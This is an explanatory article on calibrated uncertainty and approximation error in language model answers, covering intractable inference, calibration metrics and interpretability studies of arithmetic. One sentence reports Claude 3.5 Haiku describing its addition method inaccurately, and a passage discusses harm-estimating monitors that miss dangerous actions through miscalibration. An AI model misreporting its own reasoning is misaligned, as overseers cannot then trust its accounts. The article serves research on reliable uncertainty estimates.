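# Calibrated uncertainty about approximation error in language model answers

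## What is approximation error in a language model's answer?

Approximation error is the gap between a language model's answer and the answer that exact computation from the same information would give. A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Many of the questions people ask these models contain all the information needed to determine the answer. For example, the product 4,387 × 6,952 is 30,498,424. A person can work this out on paper in a few minutes, but a model that has to reply at once, without writing out any working, will often get some of the eight digits wrong.

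The model has the information it needs to find the product, since the prompt contains both numbers and the rules of multiplication appear throughout its training text. It may still assign a probability of only 60% to its answer, and a probability below 100% is right because such answers are sometimes wrong. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve over 90% of three-digit products without reasoning, while five-digit products exceed what frontier models can do that way. Four-digit products fall in between, and the paper's test set consists of 1,000 of them. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that accuracy in earlier tests also dropped quickly as the numbers got longer and required more carries.

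Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes only sixteen one-digit multiplications and some adding, and the model lacks only the time or memory to do them. Other questions have exact answers that would take more time or memory to calculate than anyone can supply. Computer scientists call these questions "intractable". In both cases the model has to approximate, and the practical problem is whether its confidence in an approximate answer can match how often such answers are right.

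### Why exact inference is intractable

Homely questions are enough to run into the problem. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a proposal for an AI that explains and predicts but does not act, use the example of wet grass. It is easy to say how probable wet grass is, given that it is raining. The reverse question, how probable rain is given that the grass is wet, means weighing rain against everything else that could have wet the grass. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

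$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{wet}) = \frac{P(\text{wet} \mid \text{rain})\,P(\text{rain})}{P(\text{wet})}$$

Most of the difficulty is in computing the denominator, the probability of wet grass. In an invented example, rain has probability 0.2 and a sprinkler, the only other cause of wet grass, independently has probability 0.3. The grass gets wet with probability 0.9 after rain alone, 0.8 after the sprinkler alone, 0.99 after both, and never otherwise. Of the four combinations of rain and sprinkler, the two with rain contribute 0.185 to the probability of wet grass and the two without rain contribute 0.192. The probability of rain given wet grass is therefore 0.185 / 0.377, or about 0.49.

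If we also include snow, dew, a leaking hose and the other variables the question doesn't mention, an exact answer has to sum over every combination of their values, a step called marginalisation. With 40 unstated yes-or-no variables there are $2^{40}$ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion terms. A computer that adds a billion terms a second would finish in about 18 minutes, but each further variable doubles the work, and at 100 variables the same machine would need about 40 trillion years. If the variables don't interact, the sum breaks up into many small ones, but in general there is no such shortcut.

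The same difficulty arises with a language model's own probabilities. A model readily gives the probability of the next token, but calculating the probability that a text of a given length will end in the word "love" requires summing over all the sequences that end that way, as *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) explains. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ten free positions before the last word, there are about $10^{47}$ such sequences. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) makes the general point that each next-token step can take little computation while exact conditioning over whole texts remains hard.

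Sometimes even the next token's probabilities are too hard to compute exactly. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers documents that state a large number and then its two prime factors. A program can produce such documents quickly by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that writes from left to right has to print the number first and then find the factors, so computing exact next-token probabilities efficiently after "The prime factors of m are" would give a fast method of factoring. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, then for long enough numbers the output of any efficient model of this kind differs from the true distribution by at least 0.99, on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

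Better training would not remove this limit. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) works out which distributions one can sample efficiently token by token. It assumes only that each step is efficient, regardless of the training procedure or the depth of the network. These worst-case results prove that some error is unavoidable on some questions, but they do not show how large that error is on the questions people actually ask.

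### Amortised inference

Nobody can do the sum for every question, but a network can be trained to estimate the result. In the wet-grass case, a programmer would simulate many days, drawing the weather and the sprinkler at random and recording whether the grass got wet. The network then learns to predict from the wetness alone whether it rained. With enough simulated days, its output settles near 0.49 without anyone adding up the combinations. This is called amortised inference because the heavy computation is done once, in training, and reused for later questions. The older alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo, explores the possible explanations in random steps for each question, which Bengio and colleagues note can be very slow and inaccurate.

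The board game Go is another example of how a small amount of information can determine an enormous number of answers that take a lot of computation to work out. Its nine rules fit in about a page of code and determine the best move in every position, but computing that move exactly is infeasible. AlphaGo, which became superhuman at Go, needed a comparatively large network to approximate the best move, and it trained on games generated from the rules.

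Bengio and colleagues also describe ordinary language models as inference machines, in the space of word sequences. Such a model computes its next-token probabilities in a forward pass, which is one run of the input through the network's layers. The number of layers is fixed, so for prompts of the same length the pass does about the same amount of arithmetic whether the question is easy or hard. Any extra computation has to happen outside that pass, for instance when the model writes intermediate steps and reads them back. If the exact calculation needs more work than the pass contains, and the network has no shortcut, its output can only be an approximation. Bengio and colleagues compare this immediate output to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls "System 1", which is fast, intuitive human judgement.

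### Two sources of error

A wrong probability can come from poor computation or from poor evidence. To keep them apart it helps to borrow notation from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, who develop the 2025 proposal mathematically. $P^*$ is the process that generates the data, whose true probabilities nobody knows. $P_n$ is the exact posterior given $n$ pieces of data: start from prior probabilities $P_0$, condition on the dataset $D_n$, and the result is $P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$. $Q$ is the model's output, so that $Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to $y$ in context $x$. Then

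$$Q - P^* = (Q - P_n) + (P_n - P^*)$$

The split subtracts $P_n$ and adds it back. It is useful because the two terms have different remedies. More computation shrinks the first term, $Q - P_n$, which is the approximation error and the subject here. More data shrinks the second term, as long as the data are informative and the prior does not rule out the truth.

For the product, $P_n$ and $P^*$ both put probability 1 on 30,498,424. If the model puts 0.6 on it, the whole error of −0.4 is approximation error. A weather forecast can contain both kinds of error. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7, the exact posterior from the available records is 0.6, and the model outputs 0.8. The approximation error is +0.2 and the error from limited data is −0.1, so they partly cancel. If the model had output 0.7, it would have matched the true chance despite an approximation error of +0.1.

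$P_n$ depends on a prior. In the 2026 design the engineers choose one, but nobody has written one down for a commercial chatbot, so for many questions the chatbot's approximation error is defined only relative to a prior that somebody chooses. Questions that logic settles are an exception, because every prior that obeys the probability rules assigns probability 1 to the right product. This makes them the cleanest place to measure the first term. $Q - P_n$ includes every difference between the network and the exact posterior, including those caused by a training objective other than matching that posterior. If training rewarded a model for answers that users like, more of the same training would not necessarily bring it closer to $P_n$.

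### Three kinds of uncertainty

Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the thing being predicted, such as the next toss of a fair coin, and neither data nor computation removes it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data, and more data would reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mainly on English and then applied to a language with little written material.

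The product is a case of computational uncertainty. It fits neither description, since it involves no chance and no observation would help. Bengio and colleagues chose the name in 2025 because giving the learner more computation can reduce this uncertainty even without new data, whereas epistemic uncertainty calls for more data.

Surveys of the field mostly don't treat approximation error as a third kind of uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic, and counts the model's limitations as epistemic. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection* also lists unsuitable architectures among the causes of epistemic uncertainty, and more expressive models among the ways to reduce it. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about which model is best, which more training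 data can usually correct.

I think computational uncertainty should be kept separate from uncertainty due to missing data, because what a user can do about the doubt depends on which kind it is. There is a decent case for the two-way scheme, which combines them, because a network trained on millions more worked multiplication examples will multiply better, and those examples look a lot like data. Bengio and colleagues concede that the two kinds are related, since further training on synthetic examples reduces computational uncertainty. But a computer can generate those examples from the rules of arithmetic without observing anything.

 

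Someone who doubts the product can have the model work it out step by step, or use a calculator. A doubtful translation from a rarely written language calls for more text in that language, because thinking longer about the same few pages has limited benefit.

### A probability for a settled fact

A 60% probability for a statement that is already true or false can be read as a frequency over a class of questions. If a model multiplies many pairs of four-digit numbers without writing out the steps and gets 60% of them right, someone who knows nothing else about one of those answers can reasonably give it a 60% chance of being correct. The figure depends on the class. 4,000 × 6,000 belongs to this one but is much easier than most of the others, so a narrower class would give a different and more useful figure for it.

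The other reading treats confidence as a betting price, so 60% confidence means that 60 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the answer is correct. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that such prices must obey the rules of probability, because a bookmaker could otherwise sell the bettor a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Applied strictly, this standard is too demanding, because the rules assign probability 1 to every logical truth. If a bettor prices a ticket on the correct product of two numbers at 60 pence, anyone with a calculator can buy it and be sure of a profit.

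Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, sees a more general problem with the classical arguments. They divide reasoning only into rational and not rational, so approximate inference, "the only kind anybody does", counts as not rational, and there is no way to rank one approximation above another. Farquhar would judge approximations by the decisions they lead to on held-out data. Work on logical uncertainty instead tries to extend the theory to reasoners who cannot compute everything.

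In the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, Bayes' rule fixes $P_n$ given the data and the prior, so the statement "$P_n(y \mid x)$ is below 0.1" is either true or false. Their predictor would in practice still give the statement a probability strictly between 0 and 1, which they attribute to limited computational resources.

If we interpret confidence as a frequency, we can check it. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often its answers are correct. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

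### When the estimate is about harm

A miscalibrated product does little harm, but miscalibration matters more when a system uses a model's probability to decide whether to allow an action. Suppose an AI agent proposes an action, a second model estimates the chance of serious harm, and the system blocks anything at 1% or above. Exact inference from the available evidence would give 5%, but the second model outputs 0.2%, so the system allows the action. The error is under five percentage points, which would go unnoticed in a weather forecast.

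In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio argues that a superintelligent AI must not make confidently wrong predictions about harm, and sorts the errors in a neural network's approximate posterior into three groups. The network may include a wrong hypothesis, which tends to make the system too cautious. It may give the right hypotheses slightly wrong probabilities, which one can estimate from training errors and allow for. Or it may miss a plausible hypothesis altogether, which is the dangerous case. If the network misses the only explanation on which a new drug is lethal, the drug will look safe. Drawing more samples from the network is unlikely to expose the gap, because the network gives the missing explanation almost no probability. Bengio suggests searching more widely during training and making sure that the network at least considers the theories people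 have already proposed.

The obvious protection is a safety margin. If the estimate may be off by up to $\delta$, the system should allow an action only when the estimate is below the threshold by more than $\delta$. In the example, a margin of half a percentage point lowers the cutoff from 1% to 0.5%, which still allows an action estimated at 0.2%. Stopping it would take a margin of at least 0.8 points, and someone would have to know that in advance. Bengio and colleagues use such a margin in their interval decisions and expect the error to shrink as computation grows. They also accept that the predictor may be overconfident on rare queries after any finite amount of training, and they leave quantifying computational uncertainty to future work.

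## How is calibration measured?

To set a safety margin, we need to know how far off a model's confidence tends to be. One answer isn't enough to measure this, because an answer given with 70% confidence can be right or wrong even if the model is well calibrated. Researchers therefore ask a model many questions with known answers. For each answer they record the confidence $c_i$, and $y_i = 1$ if the answer is right or $y_i = 0$ if it is wrong. The usual measures need only the pairs $(c_i, y_i)$.

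Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions, half easy and half hard. It gets 98% of the easy questions and 42% of the hard ones right, for 700 correct answers in all. Two versions of this model give the same answers but report different confidence. The flat model always reports 70% confidence, while the two-level model reports 98% on easy questions and 42% on hard ones.

### Expected calibration error

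The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, describe the usual recipe. Sort the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin $B_m$, compare the mean confidence with the share of correct answers, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

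$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The flat model puts all 1,000 answers in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so its ECE is zero. The two-level model spreads its answers over two bins, and confidence matches accuracy in each, so its ECE is also zero.

The two-level model is much more useful, though. Suppose checking an answer costs £1 and an unchecked mistake costs £5, so checking pays when the chance of a mistake is above 20%. With the flat model, the user checks everything and spends £1,000. With the two-level model, the user checks only the hard questions for £500 and loses £50 on the ten mistakes among the easy ones.

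In their survey of the theory, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) prove that taking calibrated confidence at face value works at least as well, on average, as any other rule that uses the confidence alone. The flat model's user therefore could not have done better by reading 70% as some other number. But people may not take confidence at face value. Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *From Calibration to Collaboration*, cite an experiment in which people performed better with uncalibrated advice from an algorithm than with calibrated advice.

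### The Brier score and the log score

To tell the two models apart, we need a score that also rewards separating right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The flat model scores $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. The two-level model scores about 0.13.

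The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. This property also makes such rules attractive as training rewards. The proof takes two lines. If an answer is correct with probability $q$ and the forecaster reports $c$, the expected score is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on $c$, and $(c-q)^2$ is smallest when $c = q$.

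The same algebra splits the score into parts. Take the $n_k$ answers that share the confidence $c_k$, and let $a_k$ be the fraction of them that are correct. Their mean squared error is $(c_k - a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$. Averaging over all confidence levels, with $a$ for the overall accuracy, gives

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + a(1-a)$$

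The calibration term is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and it is zero for both models. Resolution is the squared gap between accuracy at each confidence level and overall accuracy. It is zero for the flat model and $0.28^2$, or about 0.078, for the two-level model. Subtracting 0.078 from $a(1-a) = 0.21$ leaves 0.132 for the two-level model.

A high Brier score therefore doesn't prove miscalibration, since the flat model is perfectly calibrated and still scores 0.21. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues reject it as a pure measure of calibration for this reason in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022). Gopalan and Hu point out that a large squared error may mean either that the outcome is random or that it is deterministic but too complex for the model, and the score can't distinguish the two. If the 1,000 questions are all multiplications, the uncertainty is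 purely computational, so more computation could remove all of the remaining 0.132.

The log score is another proper scoring rule. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

$$\text{LS} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

The flat model scores 0.61 and the two-level model 0.39, so the order is the same. The two rules differ most at the extremes. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 99% to 99.9% increases the Brier penalty only from 0.98 to 0.998, but increases the log penalty from 4.6 to 6.9. A wrong answer given with certainty has an infinite log penalty.

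The log score is more sensitive than the Brier score to underestimates of rare harm. Suppose the chance of harm is 5% and a model puts it at 0.2%, as in the earlier example of the blocked action. Compared with reporting 5%, the expected Brier score gets worse by about 5%, from 0.0475 to 0.0498, while the expected log score gets worse by 57%, from 0.199 to 0.313. This sensitivity also means that a few confident mistakes, or a few wrongly labelled answers, can dominate the average log score.

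### AUROC

Sometimes a user only needs to know which answers to check first. Geng and colleagues distinguish absolute confidence, which should match accuracy, from relative confidence, which only has to rank correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of the ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

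$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

Here $c^{+}$ is the confidence of the correct answer and $c^{-}$ that of the wrong one. Every pair ties for the flat model, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. For the two-level model, 490 of the 700 correct answers are to easy questions and 290 of the 300 wrong answers are to hard ones. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 67.7% of pairs and the two tie in 31.3%, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

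AUROC depends only on the order of a model's confidence scores, so a study that reports only AUROC doesn't show whether the model is calibrated. If the two-level model gave 60% and 50% instead of 98% and 42%, its AUROC would still be 0.83, but its ECE with ten bins would rise from zero to 0.23.

### What is wrong with ECE?

ECE depends heavily on where the bin boundaries are. Suppose the flat model's confidence shifts to 70.1% on the answers that are right and 69.9% on those that are wrong. With fifteen equal bins, all the answers fall into one bin and the ECE is 0.0004. With ten equal bins, a boundary at 70% separates the right answers from the wrong ones. The model now looks underconfident by 29.9 points on the right answers and overconfident by 69.9 points on the wrong ones, and the ECE is 0.42.

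Removing the bins doesn't solve the problem. If we compare confidence with accuracy at each exact confidence level, the ECE is zero when all the values are 70% and jumps to about 0.42 as soon as the two groups' values differ at all. Błasiok and colleagues show this discontinuity with two questions, where the binned ECE is either zero or about 0.5 depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even. They also cite two earlier studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models was judged better calibrated.

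Small samples also inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model spreads 1,000 answers evenly over ten bins, the accuracy in each bin will differ a little from the confidence by chance. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance differences add up instead of cancelling. The expected ECE is about 0.03, or about 0.1 with only 100 answers, so an ECE of 0.05 on a small test may be just noise. Using fewer, wider bins reduces the noise, but then overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can cancel out.

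### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues propose a different starting point. Instead of comparing confidence with accuracy level by level, ask how far one would have to move the model's confidence to make it perfectly calibrated:

$$\text{dCE}(f) = \inf_{g \,\in\, \text{cal}} \mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - g(x)|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's confidence on question $x$, and "cal" is the set of all perfectly calibrated ways to assign confidence. In the example with 70.1% and 69.9%, moving every value to 70% changes each by 0.001, so the distance is at most 0.001. If the flat model gave 80% everywhere, the distance would be 0.1, because its average confidence would have to fall by that much.

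Calibration distance is a sensible measure, but Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. An efficient method does exist when every question has equal weight and every answer is definitely right or wrong, as in a typical arithmetic test. Its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of questions.

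That gives the model's distance from calibration on the test questions. Estimating it for all the questions a model might face is harder, and a small sample can make the model look closer to calibrated than it is. Qiao shows that, in the worst case, the sample size needed for a reliable estimate grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible questions. That square root is 9,000 for the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, but it is enormous for questions in ordinary language.

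In practice researchers can use a substitute, such as the smooth calibration error:

$$\text{smCE}(f) = \sup_{w} \mathbb{E}\bigl[w(f(x))\,(y - f(x))\bigr]$$

The weights $w$ lie between −1 and 1 and pick out the confidence levels where the model errs. They may change by no more than the confidence itself changes. If they could jump from −1 to 1 between 69.9% and 70.1% confidence, the formula would give the ECE of 0.42. With this limit, the result is below 0.001.

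A smooth error of 0.01 can mean a true distance from calibration of anywhere from about 0.01 to about 0.1, up to constant factors. Błasiok and colleagues prove that no measure using only confidence and correctness can narrow this range in general. If bins are used, they suggest adding the bin width to the ECE, which gives an upper bound on the distance. Devic and colleagues also recommend a smoothed version of ECE. In their review of 40 methods for estimating language models' uncertainty, most papers reported standard measures such as ECE or the Brier score on simple question-answering tasks.

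### Multicalibration

A model with a distance of zero can still be badly miscalibrated on particular kinds of question. The flat model is 28 points underconfident on easy questions and 28 points overconfident on hard ones, and these errors cancel out. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives a more realistic example, in which a calibrated model is underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about citations to theorems in functional analysis.

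Multicalibration asks for calibration within each of many groups, which may overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced it to stop algorithms from treating people unfairly, for example by giving everyone in a poor district the same low chance of repaying a loan. Roughly, for every group $S$ in a chosen collection and every confidence level $v$, it requires

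$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid f(x) = v,\; x \in S] - v\,\bigr| \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. Their full definition also exempts a small fraction of each group.

If every question formed its own group, confidence would have to be close to 1 for each correct answer and close to 0 for each wrong one, so the forecaster would have to work out the exact answers. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore use only groups that a computation of bounded size can pick out, such as a short list of conditions or a small decision tree.

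This limit suits approximation error well. A model's accuracy at multiplication depends on properties that are easy to check, like the number of digits and the number of carries. It is reasonable to expect the model's confidence to reflect these properties, but not patterns that only the exact calculation would reveal, and multicalibration requires only the former.

It also tends to make confidence more informative. The basic method is to find a group and a confidence level where confidence differs from observed accuracy, change the confidence to match, and repeat. For the flat model, the first step raises confidence on the easy questions to 98%, and the second lowers it on the hard ones to 42%. Each step reduces the Brier score by 0.039, and together they turn the flat model into the two-level one. The number of labelled examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups,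 but searching the groups can take a lot of computing time.

Something similar to the easy-and-hard example happens in practice. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) estimated how likely answers from Qwen3-8B, an open language model, were to be correct, and first calibrated the estimates by topic. Among computer-security answers with 70–80% confidence, the estimates looked well calibrated, with mean confidence of 76.1% and accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers and 90.6% otherwise, though mean confidence was about 76% in both groups.

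Adding groups based on the written reasoning reduced the Brier score by 4.5–15.0% on four question sets, compared with calibrating by topic alone. But Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can improve the score only if they add information about the errors beyond what the existing groups provide.

### What counts as a correct answer?

All of these measures assume that someone has marked each answer right or wrong. This is easy when the answer is the product of two numbers, but free-form answers can express the same fact in many ways. Requiring the exact wording of a reference answer would mark many good answers wrong, and counting shared words introduces its own bias. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that the results are skewed when the marking method and the confidence method both depend on the same other factor, such as answer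 length. If long answers get low marks and low confidence, the confidence will seem to predict mistakes even if it only tracks length.

The usual alternative is to have another language model judge the answers. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), the judge receives the question, the model's answer and a reference answer, and decides only whether the two answers match. Different models judge the training and test sets, so that a method can't score well by learning one judge's tendencies.

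This can work well for short answers. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports a manual check of 100 outputs that found one case where the judge disagreed with a human, over a longer paraphrased answer. The setup required a single, clearly marked final answer, so the result is weak evidence about essays or long explanations, where some claims may be right and others wrong.

A judge's mistakes can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The flat model's measured accuracy would be 72.5%, for an ECE of 0.025. The two-level model's would be 93.5% on easy questions and 51.5% on hard ones, for an ECE of 0.07. The two-level model is the better one, but it gets the higher ECE even though both are perfectly calibrated.

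*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having humans also mark a sample of the answers, to estimate the judge's two error rates and correct for them. In the example, $(0.725 - 0.20)/(0.95 - 0.20)$ recovers the true accuracy of 70%. However, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying the same error rates to two models can reverse their ranking if the judge is more accurate on one than on the other. The correction could also go wrong within a single test if the judge makes more mistakes on hard questions, so the human-marked sample should include enough hard and easy questions to estimate the error rates separately for each.

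## Why are a language model's errors hard to predict?

ECE and the Brier score describe how a model did on a whole test, but a user usually has one new question whose answer nobody has checked. A natural way to judge that answer is to look at how the model did on similar questions. If it multiplied 4,387 by 6,951 correctly, it seems likely to get 4,387 × 6,952 right. Whether this works depends on how the model's mistakes are distributed across the possible questions.

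### Smooth and stationary error

Let $e(x)$ be the probability that the model gets question $x$ wrong. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, $e(x)$ is either 0 or 1. We also need a distance $d(x, x')$ between two questions, such as the number of characters in which they differ. The error is smooth if nearby questions have similar chances of a mistake:

$$|e(x) - e(x')| \le L\,d(x, x')$$

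The error is smoother when the constant $L$ is smaller. With $L = 0.01$, changing one character changes the chance of a mistake by at most one percentage point. The inequality sets no limit when $L = 1$, because it then allows a one-character change to turn certain success into certain failure.

The error is stationary if it has the same statistical pattern everywhere. To make this exact, describe each question by a list of numbers and treat $e$ as a random function. Its average must be the same for every question, and the covariance between the errors on two questions must depend only on the difference between them:

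$$\mathbb{E}[e(x)] = \mu, \qquad \text{Cov}\bigl(e(x), e(x')\bigr) = k(x - x')$$

If a model gets 2% of two-digit products and 40% of four-digit products wrong, its error is not stationary. The error could still be smooth, for instance if it rises gradually as the numbers get longer. Mistakes that occur at random and at the same rate everywhere are stationary but not smooth.

### Borrowing from similar questions

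The simplest error estimator is the nearest-neighbour method. It takes the $k$ marked questions closest to the new one and averages their errors:

$$\hat{e}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e(x_i)$$

If these neighbours all lie within a distance $r$ and the error changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the estimate is off by at most $Lr$, plus some noise if we know only whether each answer was right.

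If the error isn't smooth, using a model's results on neighbouring questions to estimate confidence can make the estimate worse. Suppose a model gets 60% of some kind of question right, and its result on one question is unrelated to its results on the neighbours. An estimator that copies the single nearest result will give a confidence of either 100% or 0% and be wrong 48% of the time, for a Brier score of 0.48. Ignoring the neighbours and always saying 60% gets a better score of 0.24. Confidence can therefore still be calibrated when errors are irregular, because 60% is right on average, but it can't discriminate between right and wrong answers, because the neighbours give no information about which are which.

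A Gaussian process is a more elaborate estimator, and suits a continuous quantity such as the gap $Q - P_n$ better than right-or-wrong marks. It treats the unknown gap as a random function whose values at any set of questions have a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel sets the covariance between two questions. A standard choice is

$$k(x, x') = \sigma^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x,x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

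where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the gap and $\ell$, the length scale, is roughly how far apart two questions can be before one stops being informative about the other. Suppose we know that the gap at one question is $z_1$, and the average gap is zero. At a question a distance $d$ away, the method estimates a gap of $\rho z_1$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho = \exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$.

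If the questions are a tenth of a length scale apart, $\rho$ is 0.995 and the standard deviation is about $0.1\sigma$. A jump of $\sigma$ in the gap between them would be a ten-standard-deviation event, which the method treats as practically impossible. The formula for the standard deviation doesn't include the observed gap $z_1$, so once someone has fixed $\sigma$ and $\ell$, the reported uncertainty depends only on where the marked questions are. It is just as narrow where errors vary sharply as where they are steady.

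Using one $\sigma$ and one $\ell$ everywhere assumes that the error is stationary. A length scale that suits easy questions will be too long for hard ones. A very short length scale avoids overconfidence, but the method then uses almost no information from similar questions and falls back on the overall average, like the flat model that gave 70% for everything. Mathematicians also use Gaussian processes in numerical integration, where they can often count on the function being smooth.

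*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) shows how a model's error can jump between two similar questions. GPT-4 correctly gave 622.4 when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. The questions differ by two characters and need the same steps, but the first uses the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which is common on the internet.

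Two questions can be close together in spelling but far apart in how often their formulas occur, so whether the error varies smoothly from one question to another depends on how distance is measured. Error predictors are trained to identify which differences matter. How accurate they can be depends partly on how the model arrives at its answers.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They built a network that imitates parts of the model but is easier to interpret. Its units, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They then identified which features influence others, and tested mechanisms they found this way by suppressing features in the original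 model.

Two calculations run side by side when the model reaches the equals sign. The first works with rough sizes. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into one for sums near 92. The other works only with last digits. A feature for a number ending in 9 feeds into one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds into one for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

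When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added the units first and carried the 1, as schoolchildren learn to do. This explanation doesn't match the calculation they had traced, so a user could not have used it to predict which sums the model is likely to get wrong.

The way the two results combine suggests how a small inaccuracy could turn into a large error. In a simplified version, the answer is the number ending in 5 that lies closest to the rough estimate. Any estimate between 90 and 100 gives 95, so an estimate of 92 still leads to the right answer despite being off by 3. But an estimate of 89 would give 85, which is off by 10. The answer can therefore switch abruptly from right to wrong even when the estimate's inaccuracy changes only gradually from one sum to the next.

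Questions that look unrelated can also share a source of error. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication can be calculated from the volume number and the year the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues substituted a feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A fault in this feature could therefore cause errors in both sums and citation years, and an estimator that compares questions by their wording would not detect the connection.

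These findings come from selected examples. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The readable network is also an imperfect copy of the model.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied simple arithmetic more systematically in four open models. They mostly analyzed Meta's Llama3-8B on problems such as 226 − 68, with numbers up to 300. They found that about 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to produce the right answers.

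Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. One neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number has a particular digit in a particular place. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and together they give it the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work independently and no overall procedure connects them.

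To check that the rules produce the answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons belonging to one rule and tested the model again. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on questions that the rule covers, and by less on other questions. The model still got most of the covered questions right because other rules also supported the correct answer.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones and found that more heuristic neurons applied to the questions the model got wrong, so a shortage of applicable rules doesn't explain the errors. But on those questions the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. A neuron may respond to most even numbers but miss a few, or add very little to the right answer's score. To predict an error, someone who knew every rule would still have to measure how strongly each neuron responds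 to the particular question.

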